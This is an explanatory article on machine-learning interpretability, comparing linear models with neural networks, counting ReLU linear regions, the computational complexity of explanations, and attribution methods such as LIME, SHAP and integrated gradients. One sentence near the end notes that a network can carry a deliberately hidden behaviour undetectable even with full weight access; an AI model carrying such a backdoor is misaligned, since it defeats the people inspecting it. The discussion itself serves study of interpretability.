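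Another commenter thought structure also matters. Discovering that a network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a huge diagram would be a major advance, even if researchers couldn't read the diagram. People who use such diagrams directly know the method from the start. A third commenter blamed learning for making networks hard to understand. People can understand a network if they choose the meaning of every neuron and set the weights by hand, as with the switch network, and the models that look transparent in textbooks are mostly hand-made too. Someone else pointed to large systems that people built and can still work with, such as the Unity game engine. A sceptic replied that nobody could label a billion parts that a program had learned from data.

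Wentworth's argument applies best to models with internal quantities that nobody measured, and an ordinary linear model has none. Its labels belong to its inputs, and "floor area" fits because somebody measured the flats. But even an input column may not contain what its label says. In the pneumonia records used by Caruana and colleagues, the heart rate column contains a zero for 91% of patients, which means that staff either took no reading or assumed the rate was normal. No patient has a recorded value between 40 and 120, the range that includes most healthy people. The researchers noticed the problem because the model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape.

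### The case for simple models

Even with these flaws, simple models may be the better choice when mistakes have serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with separate explanations. She calls it a myth that understandable models must be less accurate. In her experience, logistic regression and short lists of rules usually perform about as well as neural networks on tables with meaningful columns, once analysts have prepared the data properly.

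Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending that needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Fewer entries also mean fewer mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

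A linear model can be nearly as short. Rudin presents one that adds a point for each of four items about past arrests and youth, and subtracts a point for people released at 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 27% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. This is logistic regression with weights of 1 and −1. Such models are easy to use but hard to find. The method behind this one considers every whole number from −10 to 10 as a possible weight, so 20 candidate inputs allow more than 10^26 combinations. Rudin accepts that good simple models take more computing and expertise, and thinks that high-stakes decisions justify both.

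Matching COMPAS doesn't show that simple models can match the best machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. But Rudin cites studies in which many methods, simple and complex, predicted reoffending about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and her team gained more by finding faults in the data, which readable models made easier. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize and was at least as accurate as the black boxes.

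She expects this because finite data often allow a large set of different models with nearly the same accuracy, called a Rashomon set, and a large and varied set is likely to include a simple model. With the duplicated floor area, for example, infinitely many pairs of weights predict equally well, and one of them, 12 and 0, is easy to read. But having so many accurate models also makes the weights of any one of them unreliable as evidence about the world, so the readable model is not guaranteed to describe the world better than the others.

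Additive models are the strongest candidates where a handful of rules is too crude. For the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues fitted a curve to each of 46 inputs and then added the 10 most useful of the 1,035 possible pairs, which a reader can view as coloured maps. They compared the results with logistic regression and with two methods that combine many small models. The figures are AUCs, so higher is better:

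| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but neural networks in the 1990s outperformed logistic regression on these pneumonia data, and the same margin here would put them roughly level with the additive model.

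Reading the curves also revealed the false benefit of asthma, which the researchers could remove by flattening one graph. The curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, probably because these patients also got faster or more intensive care. The original project hadn't recognised either of these last two problems, so finding them is the paper's best evidence for transparency.

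### Tables, images and text

Recent work supports a modest version of Rudin's claim about tables. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model with interactions on TALENT, a large collection of prediction tasks. It ranked in the top third against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories, which is a good result for a readable model, though several methods did better. They also found that the additive structure helped when the test data differed systematically from the training data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together.

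It is less certain that the accurate additive models are readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps for pairs of inputs are often too jagged for practitioners to interpret or compare with what they know about the subject. His model allows each pair only a single lopsided, bell-shaped hill. On six datasets it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them, so some of the accuracy of models with pairs may depend on the jagged detail. Rule lists have a milder form of the problem. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off "interpretable" models often contain superfluous conditions. Someone who goes down the CORELS list in order might explain a prediction by saying that a man is not between 18 and 20, is not between 21 and 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three offences, when only the last condition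 matters. The paper recommends having a program compute the shortest correct explanation, as one would for an opaque model.

Others reject Rudin's rule on principle. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models can't adequately capture many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This objection doesn't apply when a simple model is equally accurate, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) still considers models that are interpretable by design often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data. It also describes a newer compromise, GAMformer, in which a large pretrained network reads a dataset and produces the curves of an additive model in one step. People can inspect the curves without understanding the network.

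None of this transfers easily to images or language. A column in a table has the same meaning in every row, whereas the five-hundredth pixel may be fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so no single weight or curve for that pixel could help to recognise a dog. Adding terms for pairs of pixel values doesn't solve the problem, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and about 11 billion pairs, and a dog is a pattern across thousands of pixels that can appear anywhere. In text, "good" counts in favour of a film unless the review says "not good" or "nobody could call this good". Additive models lose accuracy when, as here, the effect of one input depends on many others.

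Rudin agrees that a model using only a few pixels would make no sense, and proposes a different kind of interpretable model for images. Her colleagues trained networks to recognise birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The final score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. The networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A person can read the sum and look at the matching parts. But a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and the sum doesn't show whether that network relied on colour, shape or lighting.

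This arrangement is close to Lipton's simple model with uninterpretable inputs, except that here the inputs come with pictures. Language models have the same arrangement without the pictures. GPT-3's last step scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of unlabeled numbers produced by the earlier layers.

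## What full access to a network's weights gives

The last step of GPT-3 is a weighted sum, and so are most of the steps before it. Anyone who has the weights of a ReLU network can rewrite it exactly as a collection of linear models, so there is some truth in the claim that a neural network is "just" a lot of linear models. Whether the rewriting helps explain the network depends on how many linear models there are and how much of the input space each one covers.

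### One linear model for each region

For any particular input, each hidden neuron is either on (its sum is positive, so the ReLU has no effect) or off (it contributes nothing). Without the neurons that are off, the network just computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are equivalent to a single linear model. The same linear model applies to every input that turns on the same neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) calls the list of which neurons are on and off an activation pattern, and the set of inputs that produce it an activation region.

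In the switch network, both hidden neurons depend only on the sum of the inputs, s = x1 + x2:

h1 = ReLU(s)

h2 = ReLU(s − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The first neuron turns on when s passes 0 and the second when s passes 1, which gives three cases:

| s | neurons that are on | calculation | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0 | neither | 0 − 2·0 | 0 |
| above 0, up to 1 | the first | s − 2·0 | s |
| above 1 | both | s − 2·(s − 1) | 2 − s |

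The fourth pattern, with only the second neuron on, never occurs, because a sum above 1 is also above 0. The network therefore consists of three linear models: 0, x1 + x2 and 2 − x1 − x2. The two sensitivity maps seemed to contradict each other because they came from different models. With both inputs at 0.2, the sum is 0.4, so the second model applies and each input has a weight of 1. With both at 1, the sum is 2, so the third model applies and each input has a weight of −1.

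The other network that solves the switch task, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), outputs x1 − x2 when the first input is larger and x2 − x1 when the second is. The two networks give the same output for all four settings of the switches, but they divide the space between those settings into different pieces.

In the first switch network, the boundaries between regions are two parallel lines. In a deeper network, the boundaries bend where they meet the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that each activation region is still convex, which means that a straight line between two inputs in the same region stays inside it.

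The number of regions depends on how a region is defined. For example, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) has one activation pattern for positive s and another for negative s, yet it equals s everywhere, so it is a single linear model. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in use. They give an example network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that has three, four, five or seven regions, depending on the definition.

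### How many regions there are

A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns and at most that many regions. With few inputs and one hidden layer, it has far fewer. For example, 20 neurons in one layer draw 20 straight lines across the plane of two inputs, dividing it into at most 211 regions.

Adding layers can greatly increase the number of pieces. In the switch network, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as s goes from 0 to 2. If we double this output, so that it ranges from 0 to 2, and feed it to a second copy of the network as its s, the new output rises and falls twice, which makes four pieces. A third copy makes eight. Ten copies in a row have only 20 hidden neurons but produce 1,024 pieces between s = 0 and s = 2.

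Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as folding. The first copy gives s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 the same output, so whatever later layers do to that output happens in both places. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) has a version with four neurons per layer, where each layer quadruples the number of pieces. Montúfar and colleagues also derived a general lower bound on the maximum number of regions. By their formula, a network with two inputs and five layers of 20 neurons can have at least 21 billion regions with well-chosen weights. The same 100 neurons in a single layer can produce at most 5,051.

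Trained networks have far fewer regions than that. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in flat slices through the space of possible images. Before training, a network with N neurons had about N²/2 regions in a slice, roughly as many as a single layer of N neurons would produce. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800. The number changed little over 20 passes through the training data. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they found that a straight line through the same space crosses about as many regions as the network has neurons. They also added a little random noise to the weights of a network built by folding, and most of its regions disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never destroys a region. Both findings hold, because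 when a network has many tiny regions, the change can have to be very small to preserve them all.

These low counts apply only to slices of the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Hanin and Rolnick's limit on the average number of regions grows steeply with the number of inputs. For 60 neurons and 784 inputs, the limit is no tighter than 2^60, about a billion billion. The low counts therefore don't show that a trained network has few enough linear models for someone to read them all.

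### Language models on one input

Most current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so they don't divide into linear pieces. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) showed that a similar rewriting still works for one text at a time. Swish, a common smooth function, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor at 0.88, Swish becomes multiplication by a constant, which is linear and gives the right answer for 2. For an input of 1, the frozen version gives 0.88 instead of the correct 0.73.

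Golden froze all such factors in a language model, including the proportions in which attention layers mix information from different tokens. What remains is a sum with one matrix, or grid of weights, for each token of the text:

output = J1·(embedding of token 1) + J2·(embedding of token 2) + …

In models with up to 14 billion weights, this sum reproduced the model's final list of numbers with a relative error below 10^−13, which is close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The matrices are valid only for that text, and even a slight shift in the embeddings changes them greatly.

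Exactness on a single input is easy to achieve, however. For any list of numbers that aren't all zero and any desired output, some matrix turns one into the other, so even a table of memorised answers has an exact linear map for each entry. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own intermediate values. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, predicted "most". When Golden converted the strongest patterns in the matrices back into words, the output side gave plausible continuations such as "most" and "first", and the input side gave "bridge" and "Marin" along with words with no clear connection to the text. In a pilot test, he took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of another model and applied them to the text "Here is a painting of the". The model then described a painting of the Golden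 Gate Bridge.

The matrices contain useful information, but there is a lot to sort through. Each matrix for the Llama model has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so explaining a single prediction from an eight-token text takes about 75 million numbers. Because some factors are frozen, the matrices also describe only what each token contributed given how the attention layers weighted it, not why the layers weighted it that way.

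### Why an exact rewriting explains so little

The three formulas for the switch network make it easy to see that the output climbs until the sum reaches 1 and then falls, which is hard to see from the nine weights. But this advantage disappears quickly as networks grow. Hanin and Rolnick's network with three layers of 20 neurons has 16,750 weights and constants. In each region, its ten outputs, one per digit, are linear models with 785 numbers each. Writing out these models for the roughly 1,800 regions in a single slice would take about 14 million numbers, more than 800 times as many as the network contains. The list would also make it hard to see that all these models come from the same few weights, and that neighbouring regions usually differ by just one neuron.

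Each linear model on the list also covers only a small range of inputs. The model for one image holds only until a change to the image switches any neuron on or off. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from a typical input to the nearest such boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so each model covers smaller changes in a larger network. With a true linear model, as Räz pointed out, a person who has tested a change on one flat knows its effect on every flat. In the rewritten network, the nonlinearity lies in which linear model applies to a given input, and finding that out requires running the network.

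To test whether a single linear model could approximate a whole network, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, trained small networks on four datasets and fitted a linear model to each network's outputs. The figures are R² values, the share of variation that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Dataset | Linear regression on the data | Network | Linear imitation of the network | Match between imitation and network |
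|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Californian house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Artificial wavy curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For medical costs, the linear imitation captured 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but none of the network's advantage over ordinary regression. This result was almost inevitable, although Eshbaugh presents it as a warning against trusting simple imitations. If a network predicts the data well, the linear model that best fits the network will be close to the one that best fits the data. Any advantage the network has over linear regression comes, by definition, from the part of its behavior that no single linear model can imitate.

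The forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* concerns the inside of networks, where adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers often adds or removes a recognisable property, such as sunglasses in a generated face. In the comments, its author agreed that the relation between a network's inputs and outputs is clearly not linear.

### Questions with definite answers

Someone who can't read a whole network can still ask narrower questions and let a computer work out the answers from the weights. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed to compare kinds of model by how much computation such answers take. They imagine a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers, and an author who demands to know why a paper failed. The editor could give three sorts of answer:

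- A *smallest change* is the fewest inputs that someone would have to alter to get a different output. The paper would have passed with a better motivation and two fewer formulas.
- A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs whose values fix the output whatever the other inputs are. The journal rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font size below 11 points. The smallest sufficient reason is the one with the fewest inputs.
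- A *count* says how many of the possible inputs with some given property would get a certain output. Of the papers that don't cite the journal, it accepts one in twenty.

For a linear model, the first two are easy. Suppose a model has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if 3a + 2b + c is at least 3. When all three inputs are 1, the sum is 6, so the answer is yes. We can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the inputs by weight and starting with the largest. If a stays at 1, the sum is at least 3 even when b and c are both 0, so {a} is sufficient. The set {b, c} is also sufficient, since 2 + 1 = 3, but it is larger, and neither b nor c is enough alone.

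The smallest change that flips the answer can be found the same way. Setting a to 0 lowers the sum to 3, and the answer is still yes. Setting b to 0 as well lowers the sum to 1 and changes the answer to no, so the smallest change involves two inputs. For an input that is currently 0, the procedure is the same but with the sign of its weight reversed.

Sorting works because each input has a fixed effect. The input a is worth 3 points whatever the other inputs are, so no combination of a given size can do better than the inputs at the top of the list. In the switch network, the effect of the second switch depends on the first, so it can't be ranked by a single number. In larger networks, inputs that have no effect individually may fix the output together, and a program may have to try combinations. With 100 inputs there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, and for each set the program has to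 check that none of the 2^90 settings of the other inputs changes the output.

Cleverer methods might avoid most of this work. To find out, Barceló and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with their size. For problems in P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, and computers can usually handle large cases. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes", such as a proposed set of changes that flips the output, and coNP contains those for which it can quickly check evidence for a "no". The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, and #P contains problems of counting solutions, which most researchers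 consider harder still.

The results cover ReLU networks, linear models with a yes-or-no output, and decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. All three kinds of model have on-off inputs.

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
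| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Networks are hard to analyze because they can imitate any logical formula. The second neuron of the switch network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), computes "and" for inputs of 0 or 1, and ReLU(1 − x1) computes "not". With enough such neurons, a network can encode a logical puzzle, outputting 1 for solutions and 0 for everything else. Determining whether any change to the inputs would turn a 0 into a 1 then means determining whether the puzzle has a solution. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder still because it combines a search for a set of inputs with a search through every setting of the rest.

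The table shows that linear models are easier than networks on the first three questions, so the common belief about linear models is true in that precise sense. It doesn't rank linear models against trees, since each is easier on one question. Räz compared them by quite different standards and didn't find a common measure either. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds the question of how many inputs could change without affecting the output. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether the bank would still have refused her if her income had been higher. This question is also in P for linear models and decision diagrams, and harder for networks under standard assumptions.

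### Hard questions about linear models

The counting problem in the last row of the table is as hard for linear models as for networks. In the small example, it is easy to count by hand the inputs that get a yes. Of the eight possible inputs, five do: the four with a = 1, and the one with a = 0 and b = c = 1. With hundreds of inputs and weights of many digits, nearly every combination may have a different sum, and nobody knows a fast way to count exactly how many reach the threshold.

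But linear models still have an advantage over networks in counting. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in point-scoring models like Rudin's, a program can count easily by going through the inputs one by one and recording how many combinations lead to each possible sum. For linear models with any weights, fast methods can approximate the true count as closely as one likes. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no such methods exist for networks.

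SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods, scores each input by its average contribution to a prediction. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that computing exact SHAP scores for logistic regression is #P-hard (at least as hard as every counting problem in #P), even if all inputs are statistically independent. For linear regression and decision trees with independent inputs, exact scores can be computed in polynomial time.

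The S-shaped curve makes exact SHAP scores harder to compute for logistic regression than for linear regression. The SHAP scores for a prediction add up to the gap between that prediction and the model's average output, so anyone who can compute the scores can also compute the average. In linear regression, the average output is the output for the average input, but this generally isn't true in logistic regression. Suppose a logistic regression's weighted sum is −2 for half of all cases and 4 for the other half. The average sum is 1, which the curve turns into 0.73, but the average of the two outputs, 0.12 and 0.98, is 0.55. Computing the exact average may require going through every combination of inputs, and 40 on-off inputs have about a trillion combinations.

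SHAP is hard to compute for linear regression too when the inputs depend on one another, as they do in most real data. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that this holds even under naive Bayes, one of the simplest statistical models of dependent inputs.

Neither result is a reason to avoid logistic regression. An analyst can explain the log odds instead of the probability. The log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so their SHAP scores are easy to compute when the inputs are independent. Averaging the model's output over 10,000 random inputs usually gives the average probability to within 0.01. The proofs rule out a fast method that is always exact, but few users of SHAP need one.

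### Circuits and regions

Researchers who study a network's internal parts often look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable task. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even if the circuit has to work for only one input. Many variants of the problem are also hard, and accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

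They also identified more modest problems that computers can solve quickly. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so a program that deletes neurons one at a time must reach a point where the next deletion breaks the circuit. The circuit just before that deletion is a solution, although it may be far larger than the smallest working circuit.

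Stargalla and colleagues showed that a program can quickly tell whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region, but that this problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Someone who has every weight of a deeper network may therefore still have no fast general way to find out whether it is just a linear model. Counting the regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, and for deeper networks, under standard assumptions, no fast method can even roughly approximate the number.

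### What the hardness results assume

The running times implied by these results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and one such assumption was recently refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logical puzzle, takes exponential time to solve, meaning that each additional variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a refutation found by OpenAI's AI, which OpenAI released with a machine-checked proof on October 26, 2026. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Stargalla and colleagues had used the hypothesis to derive minimum running times for questions about regions, and those minimums are now unsupported.

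The NP-hardness results, including theirs, depend only on P and NP being different, which is still an open question. The new 3-SAT methods are faster than exponential but don't run in polynomial time. The results for counting and for SHAP rely on a similar assumption about #P, which the refutation doesn't affect either.

Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change is harder in a network with 36 layers than in one with six, assuming that each level of a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strictly harder than the one below.

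### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If finding the smallest change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, no fast method works for all of them, assuming P and NP differ, but the problem may still be easy for a particular network. The networks in the proofs are built to encode logical puzzles rather than trained on data like the ones people use. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and would like to see an analysis of what makes a model hard to interpret in practice. Programs routinely solve large NP-complete problems from industry, such as scheduling. Small networks pose no difficulty, since a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 on-off inputs.

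Trained networks have far fewer linear regions in a slice than the folding construction allows, so the usual case is far from the worst case. The same may not hold for explanations. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in networks with a few dozen or a few hundred neurons, and having few regions in a slice doesn't make it easy to find a smallest sufficient reason among 784 pixels. Nobody has proved that training produces networks for which these questions are easy.

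Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately build a network with a hidden behaviour that no examiner with realistic computing power could detect, even with access to all of its weights.

Full access therefore helps more with some questions than with others. For any particular input, the owner of a network can easily compute the output, every activation and the effect of a slight change. Claims about what the network would do whatever values its other inputs took can require a great deal of computation to check, because they cover cases nobody has run. In a linear model, many such claims follow directly from the weights.

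Even then, an answer that is easy to compute may be useless to a person. For example, a linear model might have a million on-off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and output yes if at least 500,000 are on. When every input is on, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason is a list of 500,000 inputs.

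## Explaining single predictions after the fact

When a bank turns down a loan, the applicant usually wants a short explanation of that one decision. Most explanation software produces an attribution, which scores each input variable by how much it contributed to one output. A linear model provides these scores directly, as when the rent of 880 euros split into 200, 600 and 80. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) therefore marks post hoc explanations as "not needed" for linear models but lists several kinds for neural networks.

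The four best-known attribution methods each give a network something like the coefficients of a linear model. They compute these in different ways, and the differences matter even for the switch network. When both switches are on, the network correctly outputs 0, and turning off either one changes the output to 1.

### The gradient as a local coefficient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network's score is nonlinear, but a linear model approximates it for images very close to a given one. The weights of that model are the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation calculates all of them in a single pass. A saliency map displays their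 sizes as a picture, in which the brightest pixels are those where a slight change affects the score most.

Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained their network only on image labels, not object positions. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did use positions in training. The maps therefore contained information about where the objects were.

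In a ReLU network, the gradient is the list of weights of the linear model that applies to the input, so when both switches are on, each entry of the gradient is −1.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a slight change in x has no effect, yet setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

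### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need the network's weights, only the ability to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many variants by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
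3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few of the parts, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

The linear model g is the one that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,

sum over variants z of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the original model, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink. Eshbaugh's linear imitations had to match a network across a whole dataset, but LIME's only has to match it near one input.

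When both switches are on, the switch network's input has four variants, counting the original. The network outputs 0 if both inputs are kept, 1 if only the first or only the second is kept, and 0 if neither is. If each deletion halves a variant's weight, the best linear model gives both inputs a coefficient of −0.33. If each deletion cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients are −0.82, and if all variants count equally, they are 0. The explanation depends on σ, a setting that is not part of the network.

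Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear model may fit badly even close to the input, and suggested measuring and reporting the fit. When each deletion halves the weight, the linear model accounts for only a fifth of the variation among the four outputs, so a user should be wary of relying on its coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that the choice of parts can rule out the right explanation. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches will show that it relies on the overall tint.

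The LIME paper's best example is a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it hadn't seen. LIME revealed that some of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A linear approximation was good enough here because nobody needed the exact coefficients. Seeing "Posting" among the influential words raised suspicion, and anyone could then confirm the problem by counting words in the data.

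### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with none of the inputs known and adds them one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over every possible order. If v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and there are n inputs, the score of input i is

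sum over sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose an unknown switch counts as off. If the first switch joins before the second, the output rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 when the second joins. The first switch gets a credit of +1 and the second gets −1. In the other order the credits are reversed, so each switch's average credit is 0.

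More often, an unknown input takes values from the data, and v(S) is the average prediction over those values. In the rent model, suppose the average flat has 60 square metres and half of all flats have a balcony, so the average prediction is 960 euros. If the inputs are independent, an input's score in a linear model is its weight times its difference from the average. For the flat of 50 square metres with a balcony, floor area scores 12 × (50 − 60) = −120 and the balcony scores 80 × (1 − 0.5) = 40. Adding both scores to 960 gives the prediction of 880 euros. If the switch network's data contain its four cases equally often, each switch scores −0.25 instead of 0.

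Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing input must score zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, that input's score must not fall. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights its variants by a particular formula that favours variants with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs. This gives a practical way to estimate the scores, since calculating them exactly can be very slow even for logistic regression.

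SHAP is more arbitrary than the proof makes it sound. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the scores are unique only after someone has chosen v, the rule for unknown inputs. Suppose the rent data has two identical columns for floor area, and the model multiplies the first by 12 and ignores the second. Lundberg and Lee define v by averaging the model's output over cases that match the known inputs. Knowing the second column then reveals the first, so the two share the credit and each scores −60 for the small flat. If v instead fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, the first column scores −120 and the second 0.

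The second answer describes the formula better, because the formula never uses the second column. But to compute this answer, the software has to run the model on flats with 50 square metres in one column and 90 in the other, and no such flat exists. The first answer avoids impossible flats but gives credit to a column that the model doesn't use.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to fix the gradient's blindness to flat stretches by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input. If b is the baseline, the score of input i is

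(xi − bi) × (average gradient for input i along the line from b to x)

In the paper's one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

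For the switch network, the path from both off to both on raises the two inputs together. The gradient for each input is 1 until their sum reaches 1, halfway along, and −1 after that. The average is 0, so both inputs score 0. Starting with both inputs at one half would give each a score of −0.5, because the gradient is −1 along that whole path.

Integrated gradients take relatively little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per prediction, whereas the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the network to follow just one ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image. The two methods can also give different results. If a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from a baseline of 0 to values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. Sundararajan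 and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

### One prediction, several scores

With both switches on, and both off as the baseline, the methods give these results:

| Method | Score for each switch | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | Change in the output per unit, for a very small change in one input |
| LIME (each deletion halves the weight) | −0.33 | Coefficient in the linear model that best imitates the network on the variants |
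| SHAP | 0 | Average change in the output when this input switches on, over both orders |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | Total effect of this input's small changes as both inputs rise together |

All of these calculations are correct. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so by completeness the scores must sum to 0. The two switches play the same role, so their scores must be equal, which makes both 0. But a score of 0 doesn't mean that a switch didn't matter, since turning off either one flips the answer.

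The gradient does better here, partly by luck. It correctly implies that turning off one switch raises the output by 1. It also implies that turning off both raises the output by 2, but the output stays at 0.

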